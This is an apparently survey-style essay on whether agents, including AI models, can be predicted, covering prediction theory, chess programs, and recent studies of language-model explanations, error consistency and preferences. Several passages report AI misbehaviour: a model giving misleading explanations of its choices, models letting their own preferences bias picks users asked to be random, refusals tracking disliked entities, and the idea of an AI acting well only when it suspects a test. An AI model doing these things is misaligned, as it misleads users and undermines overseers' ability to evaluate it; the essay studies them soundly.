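*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies predictors that receive a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and predict the next digit. The digits could stand for a courier's daily choices, with 0 for the road and 1 for the drone. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives predictors unlimited data and computing time, and measures the Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program) of both predictors and sequences.

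For any predictor, Legg constructs a binary sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. A program runs the predictor on the digits so far and outputs the opposite of its guess. This program is just the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse the guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor guesses at random, the program can output whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor will do no better than a coin toss.

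A predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n* itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to defeat it would also have a complexity below *n*, so the predictor would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn.

Legg's theorem doesn't support Yampolskiy's claim, because complexity in Legg's sense is not intelligence, and the program that defeats the predictor does nothing clever. The theorem also applies only to a predictor that must handle every sequence up to some complexity, whereas an observer often needs to predict just one agent.

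A predictor can be much simpler than the agent it predicts if the agent's behaviour settles into a pattern. Suppose a courier chooses its route in no particular pattern for a thousand days and then takes the road every day. Its full sequence of choices is complex, because any program that reproduced it would have to include the first thousand choices. But a predictor that always predicts "road" will never be wrong after the first thousand days. Legg shows that a simple predictor can also learn any sequence that repeats itself, however long and irregular the repeated part is.

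### Agents that defy predictions

Real agents may also try to do the opposite of what someone predicts. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurance agent expects another serious accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the prediction wrong.

Scriven calls someone *contrapredictive* if they care more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they choose. Suppose a courier values the road at 0.9 and the drone at 0.8, and gets a bonus for doing what the predictor did not expect. With a bonus of 0.05, the courier takes the road even if the predictor expects it, because an unexpected drone flight is worth only 0.85. With a bonus of 0.2, the courier defies either prediction, because the drone is worth 1.0 when the predictor expects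 the road, and the road is worth 1.1 when the predictor expects the drone.

Scriven argues that nobody can rationally predict such a courier if the courier has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that the courier would take the road, the courier would work this out and take the drone instead. The information therefore implies a false prediction or none at all. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the courier can work it out. Predicting only the odds doesn't help either. If the predictor concludes that the courier will take the road 70 per cent of the time, the courier can take it 30 per cent of the time instead.

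An outsider might still predict that the courier will do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven replies that if there are many options, knowing this rules out only one of them. The outsider will also fail if the courier wants to defy the outsider and knows what the outsider knows.

A year later, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson argued in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that this proof has a hidden premise, which is that the predictor and the courier could both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the courier will do, including the courier's own calculations, while the courier has to repeat the predictor's calculations. The amount of work each has to do therefore depends on how much the other does, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both could finish.

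If only the predictor finishes, the courier has to choose without knowing the prediction, so the prediction can be correct. If only the courier finishes, the predictor can only guess. For any courier, there could be a predictor powerful enough to predict it, and for any predictor, a courier powerful enough to escape it. Scriven wanted to prove that some courier could escape every possible predictor, but that doesn't follow.

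Scriven could instead imagine a courier with no limit on its calculations, which delays its choice until it has worked out the prediction. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then be unlimited too. Neither the courier nor the predictor would ever finish unless Scriven's hidden premise is true after all, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

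Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, describe a computer program that runs a predictor on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction. A predictor that is never wrong can therefore never give an answer about this program. They conclude that no algorithm can predict every agent, and base a theory of free will on this. Like Legg's construction, theirs works against predictors of any strength, and the program needs to be no more intelligent than the predictor it defies.

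Lewis and Richardson's reply shows that such agents may be predictable in principle, but it doesn't help a weaker predictor much. If a courier can calculate far more than the robber trying to predict it, the courier will probably be the one that finishes its calculation. It can then work out which route the robber will watch and take the other.

However, this applies only to agents that want to defy predictions. Scriven accepts that a rational and benevolent person may be predictable even when they know the prediction. For example, if the customer has to be home to sign for the parcel, the courier has a reason to be predictable and can tell her when it will arrive.

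### Facts and options the predictor lacks

A predictor may also fail because it does not know everything the agent could do. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. The neighbour's offer to carry the parcel is a mild example. The observer did not think of it, but would have seen at once that it could work.

In the strong form, we would not recognise the agent's strategy as a good one even if we saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not see why the air conditioner should work, because they would not know the physics behind it. They would have to learn that physics or see the machine running, since thinking harder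 about the sketch would not be enough.

After a chess program moves, a player can often check the move by playing through the variations. An observer of a strongly uncontainable agent may be unable to check its plans this way, and might wrongly rule out the plan the agent will use.

People disagree about how often a superintelligence would do things we could not foresee. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that human psychology is complicated and only partly known, and that new ways of exploiting it have often been surprising. A superintelligence might therefore influence people in ways we would not expect. But we know some domains well. Chemists, for example, are confident that even a superintelligence could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities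 for a future with dominant AI. In the terms of *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, such knowledge makes an agent weakly predictable.

An agent can surprise us in this way without being stronger than us. Arbital notes that an AI system might search strategies that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than people overall. Many anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. The observer's problem in such cases is unfamiliarity, which experience with the system may reduce.

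### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn to foresee a stronger player's moves. AlphaZero is a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

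The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, where the correct answer was AlphaZero's choice. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often each grandmaster found AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
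| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average score rose from 24 to about 47 per cent. But there were few puzzles, so one answer could change a score by several percentage points. The fourth grandmaster's gain of six points could easily be luck. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice with such puzzles. The grandmasters did not learn one of the concepts, and Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as another difficulty.

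The scores do not measure how well grandmasters would predict AlphaZero in an ordinary game. Many moves are obvious, such as recapturing a piece, and a grandmaster would predict most of those. The researchers chose the puzzles to illustrate ideas that AlphaZero seemed to have and human players did not, so we should expect the grandmasters to do worst on them.

The results fit both Yampolskiy's argument and the objections to it. As he would expect, the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero by learning to choose better moves. Yet they could foresee more of its choices while still being much weaker than AlphaZero, and they needed to understand only the ideas that mattered in those positions.

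Some ideas may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. A person who thinks only in the usual human concepts may therefore miss much of what determines the network's moves.

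Human players can change their concepts over time. According to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), top Go professionals have come to play more like AI programs as they have learned from them. The paper compares features of whole games, such as the distance between moves and the number of captured stones. It does not test whether professionals can predict a program's next move, though players who have adopted a program's style would probably find its moves less surprising.

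### Language models predicting other models

In recent, larger tests, language models predict each other's answers, and some predictors are weaker than the models they predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave a company, and explained its answer. Five predictor models, including the fairly small gpt-oss-20b, then predicted that model's answer to a similar question that differed in at most two details. They did this once without the explanation and once with it.

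The explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also calculate how much of the possible improvement this represents:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, or 30 per cent. The actual reductions in error ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answer written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

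A weaker predictor can do better if the stronger agent tells it something about how it decides, but the predictor then depends on that account being accurate. About 6 to 15 per cent of the explanations from the models examined most closely were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It did not swerve, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women, it swerved.

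In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Explanations helped both groups. On average, they raised a weaker predictor model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted fairly well without them. For example, when the follow-up question included some background facts, it was right 62.7 per cent of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5 per cent for the weaker model. The weaker model could score below 50 per cent because it was allowed to conclude that it had no basis for a prediction.

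It is unclear how much predictors in such tests rely on the explanations they receive, since *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass them. The questions also differ from AlphaZero's puzzles, because a predictor can guess whether a model will diagnose heart disease without finding a solution that only the stronger model could find. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether models report their criteria accurately than of whether a weak predictor can predict a much stronger agent's actions in a difficult task.

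Training can also make a model easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for making a model's behaviour match the rules it states. Before this training, a predictor that did not see the rules was right 73.0 per cent of the time. Training the model to change its behaviour to fit its rules raised the figure to 78.5 per cent, but after training it only to change its explanations, the figure was 73.2 per cent. According to the paper, a vague rule pushes the model towards generic, well-behaved answers, which others can predict without reading the rule. On new questions, though, the model may still behave differently from what a predictor would expect from its stated rules.

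## Agents that pursue their goals imperfectly

A predictor who can work out the best action may still be wrong, because the agent may not take it. Suppose a grandmaster watches two beginners and sees that White can force checkmate in three moves. White wants to win, but doesn't notice the checkmate and takes a pawn. The grandmaster knew White's goal and calculated correctly, but would still have predicted the wrong move.

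### Simon on goals and surroundings

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, the economist and cognitive psychologist Herbert Simon (1996) described when a goal is enough to predict behaviour and when it isn't. He separated an adaptive system's goal from its outer environment (its surroundings) and its inner environment (what it consists of and how it works). If the system is well adapted, an observer can often predict it from its goal and surroundings alone. Someone looking at a snowy Arctic landscape can predict that many of the animals will be white while knowing little about their biology. An economist who knows that a firm maximises profit can often predict how it will change its prices after a new sales tax, without knowing how its managers make decisions.

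*The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of the same book, gives the example of an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant may be simple. It knows roughly where home is and goes around each obstacle as it reaches it, so the shape of the path comes mostly from the beach. Another small creature with a home in the same place might take much the same path. Simon suggested that human thinking is also simple, and looks complicated because people's surroundings are. But he counted most of what a person remembers as part of the surroundings, so to predict what someone will do this way, an observer would have to know a great deal about that person's memories.

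Few systems are perfectly adapted. When a task is too hard for a system, Simon wrote, the properties of its inner environment "show through". Drivers crossing a bridge normally notice only a level surface, and learn about the strength of its materials only if it is overloaded. Similarly, if a courier has one parcel and a choice of two routes, an observer can predict which it will take from its goal and a map. With twenty parcels, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which the courier could visit the addresses, far too many to check one by one. It may instead follow a simple rule, such as always driving to the nearest remaining address. An observer who worked out the shortest round trip would then often be wrong, while one who knew the rule could predict the whole route by measuring distances on the map.

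Simon later named the two kinds of rationality involved here in his 1976 essay *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. To predict a substantively rational agent, an observer needs to know nothing about the agent except its goal. It is easy to predict which coin a person will take when offered a quarter or a dime, but the choice reveals almost nothing about how they think. For harder problems, the observer also has to know how the agent deliberates.

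Simon used chess as an example of a harder problem. He reported that expert players rarely consider as many as 100 continuations before moving. They choose which ones to examine by recognising familiar patterns of pieces, and they stop searching when they find a move that is good enough. Simon called this satisficing. Two players with the same goal in the same position may therefore choose different moves if they know different patterns or have different standards for "good enough".

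### The Boltzmann choice rule

The Boltzmann choice rule, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is a precise version of the assumption that an agent is noisily rational. The probability that the agent takes action *a* is proportional to exp(β × V(*a*)), where V(*a*) is the value of the action to the agent and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. Dividing by the total for all the available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1:

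P(*a*) = exp(β × V(*a*)) ÷ Σ exp(β × V(*b*))

Suppose the road always gets the parcel there on time and the drone does so half the time, so the road is worth 1.0 to the courier and the drone 0.5. If β = 1, the courier takes the road with probability exp(1.0) ÷ (exp(1.0) + exp(0.5)) ≈ 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1.65) ≈ 0.62.

| β | Takes the road (worth 1.0) | Sends the drone (worth 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
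| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When β is 0, the courier ignores its goal and chooses at random. As β increases, the rule gets closer to maximising expected utility. A negative β would describe the anti-rational courier, which prefers whatever is worst for its goal.

An observer who knows the courier's values and β exactly can still do no better than predict the road every time, which is right 62 per cent of the time when β = 1. A smaller gap between the values makes the courier harder to predict. If the road is worth 0.9 and the drone 0.8, as in the original example, even a courier with β = 10 takes the road only 73 per cent of the time.

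To use the rule, an observer has to estimate β from the agent's past choices, and the estimate depends on the unit of utility. If we double all the values and halve β, every probability stays the same. The rule's predictions also depend on how the observer lists the options. Suppose the courier has a red drone and a blue drone and is indifferent between them. If we count them as separate options with β = 1, the probability of taking the road falls from 0.62 to 0.45.

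### Mistakes that are not random

A more serious problem is that the Boltzmann rule treats all mistakes as random. When β is positive, the rule always makes the best action the most likely one and big mistakes less likely than small ones, but a real agent may make the same big mistake every time.

Simon describes experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people had to combine new evidence with what they already knew. Their estimates did not depend on how reliable the evidence was, and seemed to ignore how likely each possibility was beforehand. Suppose a courier thinks this way. The bridge on its route is closed one day in a hundred, and a warning light at the depot is right 90 per cent of the time. When the light comes on, the bridge still has a 0.92 probability of being open, because false alarms are much more common than closures. The drone works with probability 0.8, so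 if the road works whenever the bridge is open, the courier should drive. But the courier considers only the light, concludes that the bridge is 90 per cent likely to be closed, and sends the drone.

It will do this every time the light comes on. With the correct values and β = 10, the Boltzmann rule gives the drone a probability of 24 per cent, and no positive β would raise it to one half. The observer could predict correctly by putting the courier's own estimates into the rule, but would first have to find out how the courier misreads warning lights. Simon adds that in other experiments, by Ward Edwards, people revised their estimates too little. An observer who knows only that people handle evidence badly therefore can't tell whether they will revise their estimates too much or too little.

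Even when the Boltzmann rule matches how often people choose each option, it may leave out what determines each choice. In another experiment Simon describes, people see a random sequence of two symbols, 70 per cent of them X and 30 per cent O, and earn a reward for each symbol they predict correctly. They would do best to guess X every time and be right 70 per cent of the time. But they look for patterns, guess X about 70 per cent of the time, and are right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A Boltzmann rule with β of about 2.1 also produces 70 per cent X, but an observer who knew which pattern someone thought they had seen could predict individual guesses that the rule treats as random.

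### Predicting human chess moves

Chess is a good place to study this problem because every player has the same known goal and programs can find much better moves than most people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often programs correctly predicted the move a human player made. They used games from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating is about 1500. Their nine test sets covered players rated from 1100 to 1900 and had about 500,000 positions each. They left out the first few moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves by players who were almost out of time.

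Stockfish, then the computer world champion, matched the human move between 33 and 41 per cent of the time, depending on its settings and the players' level. Websites often weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. The version that searched deepest was the best predictor of players at almost every level, even though it played far better than they did. If weak players differed from strong ones only in looking fewer moves ahead, the limited versions should have predicted them better.

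The researchers also tried Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Its best version matched at most 46 per cent of the human players' moves. They then trained the same kind of neural network on human games, so that it learned which move a person would make instead of which move would win. They called the resulting nine models Maia, and trained each on 12 million games between players of similar ratings. The models predicted between 46 and 52.9 per cent of moves correctly. The lowest accuracy came when the model trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players.

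| Program | Best accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, weakest version shown | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 5 deep | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

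Each Maia model predicted moves best for players near the level it was trained on, and less well for much weaker or stronger players. The accuracy of Stockfish and Leela did not peak around a particular level in this way. Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had it search a few continuations, as AlphaZero does. This fits Simon's view that players rely heavily on familiar patterns, though the games were also fairly fast and left little time to calculate.

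The Boltzmann rule explains part of the results. All the programs predicted moves better when the best move was much better than the second best, as it is when a player can recapture a piece. But Maia predicted mistakes, including very bad ones, better than Leela did, which would be impossible if players' mistakes were purely random. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It did significantly better than the methods they compared it with. So human mistakes in chess are partly systematic, and a program can learn them from enough examples.

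Later work has built on Maia. *Maia-2* (2024) combines the separate models into one. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which learns from human games to predict people's moves, how long they think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), whose title claims an improvement of 25 per cent, still treats Maia as the state of the art. It points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move. Maia can therefore predict a player's mistake without explaining why the player made it.

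A program that predicts a single move from a player's rating and the position cannot always be right, because two players with the same rating may choose different moves in the same position, and the same player may choose differently on different days.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors in language models

The mistakes of AI systems may also be systematic or random. In a 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal consistently. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, he noted, and they are often "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour. He and his colleagues later tested this idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

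error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose we send a courier on the same delivery many times and score each attempt 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. The table gives the results for a bad courier and a good one, calculated with the formula that Hägele and colleagues used for programming tests.

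| | On time 1 time in 10 | On time 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The good courier has a much higher error-incoherence than the other, but the two are equally predictable. An observer who always predicts "on time" for the good courier and "late" for the other will be right nine times out of ten about each. Error-incoherence therefore describes an agent's failures and does not measure how hard the agent is to predict overall.

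The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems to fix, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

The clearest result was that, on all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions. These questions were usually harder, and the models answered them correctly less often, so the result isn't just the effect in the courier table, where error-incoherence rises with success. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. That comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency.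 On some questions, a short argument may support only one or two answers while a long one could support several.

The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, and the rise was noisy. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because if a small model always gets a hard question wrong and a larger one sometimes gets it right, the larger model is more accurate but its remaining errors are less consistent. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

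In a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's essay, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. With so few participants, the survey is weak evidence even of people's opinions, and it provides little evidence of how any of the 60 behave.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this conclusion does not follow. A model with almost no bias and a tiny variance would have an error-incoherence close to 1 even if it hardly ever failed, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly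 coherent. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For example, the error-incoherence of the Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of five groups of questions. It adds that such results don't support conclusions about superintelligence.

One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they had studied only whether a model makes the same errors on each attempt. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the accompanying blog post had been sloppy, and revised it. He called the effect of size complex but the effect of length extremely robust. He also argued that the critics were confusing how often a model fails with how it fails. He said an AI that secretly pursued its own goal would be measured as biased, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true if researchers test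 the AI in situations where it acts on that goal, but it might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

An observer can learn to expect a consistent error. Once Langosco and colleagues knew that their CoinRun agent ran past the coin, they could predict that it would do so again. Even someone with a copy of the agent can't reliably predict an inconsistent error, because the copy may make a different choice. In one of Hägele and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response to a question about disconnection in nearly every attempt. Running a copy 30 times would still give a rough idea of the odds of each choice.

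Averaging can make the agent itself more predictable. When Hägele and colleagues combined several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't do this with a delivery, because it can't take several routes at once and average them. Averaging also doesn't help if training rewarded the wrong thing. The researchers believe their tasks mostly avoided this problem, but worry that where it does occur, bias would make up most of a very capable model's error.

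### Do equals predict each other best?

A predictor can go wrong by being much weaker or much stronger than the agent. This suggests that exact prediction from a known goal may work best when the two are about equally capable. For example, a beginner who asks "What would I do here?" may guess another beginner's chess move better than a grandmaster who asks the same question.

But equally capable agents do not necessarily make the same mistakes. Suppose two players each find the best of five moves 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other four at random. If each predicts that the other will do what they would do themselves, they are right with probability

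0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

A grandmaster who always names the best move predicts the other player's move correctly 60 per cent of the time. The equal player does worse because his guesses vary as the other player's moves do, just as the people guessing Xs and Os copied the variability of the sequence instead of always naming the likelier symbol. If the two equal players made exactly the same mistakes, they would predict each other perfectly, and the grandmaster would still be right only 60 per cent of the time. The hypothesis therefore holds only if equals share enough of their mistakes.

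Some of the chess evidence suggests that players of similar strength tend to choose similar moves. Each Maia model was best at predicting players near the level it was trained on, and the strong versions of Stockfish and Leela came closer to Maia's accuracy when the human players were rated well above 1900. Programs of the same type also agreed more when they were similar in strength. Versions of Stockfish that searched to depths of 9 and 11 chose the same move 74 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for versions that searched to depths of 1 and 15.

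Other results from the same study count against it. The deepest-searching version of Stockfish predicted even weak players' moves better than weaker versions did. Although that version and the strongest version of Leela both play extremely well, they agreed on only 47 per cent of moves, while Leela agreed with the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players on 57 per cent. Some of the disagreement between the two strong programs may come from positions with several equally good moves. Still, these figures suggest that how similarly two players choose moves matters more than how close they are in strength.

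McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's Maia can't settle the question, because it differs from Stockfish both in strength and in having learned from millions of human moves. A Maia model may be stronger than the players it learned from, since it picks the most likely move and so leaves out many of their rarer blunders. Maia also predicts from past behaviour, whereas the hypothesis is about predicting from a known goal. The test sets contain only human players, so they can't show how well anyone would predict an agent stronger than all of its predictors.

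In a more direct test, people with a wide range of ratings would predict the moves of players with a wide range of ratings, first without knowing how strong each player was and then knowing it. A strong player who knows that a move came from a beginner can stop looking for the best move and consider which one a beginner would notice, as chess teachers do. A beginner can't compensate in the same way for a grandmaster's skill, though the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's choices did get better at finding them. If strong players who knew the ratings predicted beginners' moves as well as other beginners did, then equals would have an advantage because other predictors don't know how the player thinks, and a capable predictor could overcome that by finding out.

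## Tests on language models: do preferences predict behaviour?

Nobody knows in advance what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything, so researchers measure its preferences in one setting and check whether they predict what it does in another. Some measure stated preferences (what the model says it prefers), and others measure revealed preferences (what researchers infer from its choices).

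Researchers often test a language model's preferences by giving it many pairs of outcomes, asking which it prefers, and looking for a utility function that fits the answers. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models answer such questions consistently, and that larger models are more consistent. But a model gives up nothing by answering that it prefers a 10 per cent fall in global poverty to a kayak, so its answers may not predict what it does.

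### Advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares the preferences of five leading models with their behaviour in separate conversations. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, do not name the models. They chose 72 entities that could receive donations and asked each model which it preferred in all 2,556 pairs. From the answers they calculated an Elo rating for each entity, as chess organisations do for players. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly. For every model, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 or 0.92, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

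The researchers then asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The advice closely followed the models' preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models had to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The researchers had not told the models to follow their own preferences, but the prompt did say that the decision was subjective, and Slama and colleagues accept that this may have implicitly allowed the models to do so.

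The correlations are probably high because the questions are so similar. A model that ranks charities by how much good they do would give the same answer to "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?", even if it did not care where the money went. Someone who only needs to predict the model's advice can still use its stated preferences to do so.

The models often declined to give advice. Slama and colleagues asked each question up to 100 times until they got an answer, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when they liked the entities less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models said that the choice was a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of their refusals about the entities they liked most. For the entities they liked least, they gave this reason in only 51 to 61 per cent of refusals, and were more likely to say that they had to stay neutral.

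A model's preferences can also affect its choices when the user asks it not to use them. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had models act as a tiebreaker for friends who could not agree how to spend a day in Los Angeles. The friends asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they liked each of 100 activities, which ranged from whale watching to bear hunting. The table shows the correlation between a model's rating of an activity and how often it picked that activity.

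| Model | No tools | Can read a clock | Can flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

When the models had no tools, an observer who knew what a model liked could predict many of its supposedly random picks. Three of the models still favoured the activities they liked when they could use a clock, even though it gave the time to a fraction of a second, which is enough to make a random choice. This may be because a model has to invent a rule for turning the time into a choice, and can do so after seeing the time. When the models could flip a coin, their preferences no longer predicted their picks.

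The models may instead have been picking what they thought was best for the friends. To test this, Betley and colleagues had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. These ratings also predicted the picks, but in most cases the models' own preferences predicted them better. When Claude Opus 4.8 picked without tools, however, its welfare ratings predicted its picks better than its preferences did.

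### Quality of work

A model that prefers one charity to another might also perform better when its work benefits that charity. Slama and colleagues tested this with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told each model that the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named entity. Two of the five models answered more accurately for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One tended to answer less accurately for entities it preferred, and two showed no clear pattern.

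Even the correlation of 0.64 reflects a tiny effect. That model answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly for the entities it liked least and 89.5 per cent for those it liked most, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. The pattern shows up only in averages over thousands of questions. Knowing which charity was involved would hardly help predict whether the model would get a particular question right.

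Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks in which the models used tools. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 16 computer security challenges from Cybench. Each model attempted every task five times for each of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities, making 1,325 attempts per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about 3 percentage points on GAIA and 5.5 on Cybench. The test could therefore easily have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ, and the researchers describe it as underpowered.

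Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used writing tasks, which leave more room for a model to do better or worse. They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were political policies, and others were numbers of lives saved among the followers of a religion, the people of a country or the members of an animal species. The researchers fitted a utility function to part of each model's choices, and on average it correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest.

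Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version with a preferred outcome at stake and another with an outcome it ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

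| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the version named first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for effort or no request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for preferred outcomes won only slightly more than half of the comparisons that were not ties (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 per cent), and the difference could easily be chance. Any average effect is therefore far smaller than that of asking for effort. Asking for effort made the technical reports about 66 words longer on average, while having a preferred outcome at stake made them 1.6 words longer, which could also be chance.

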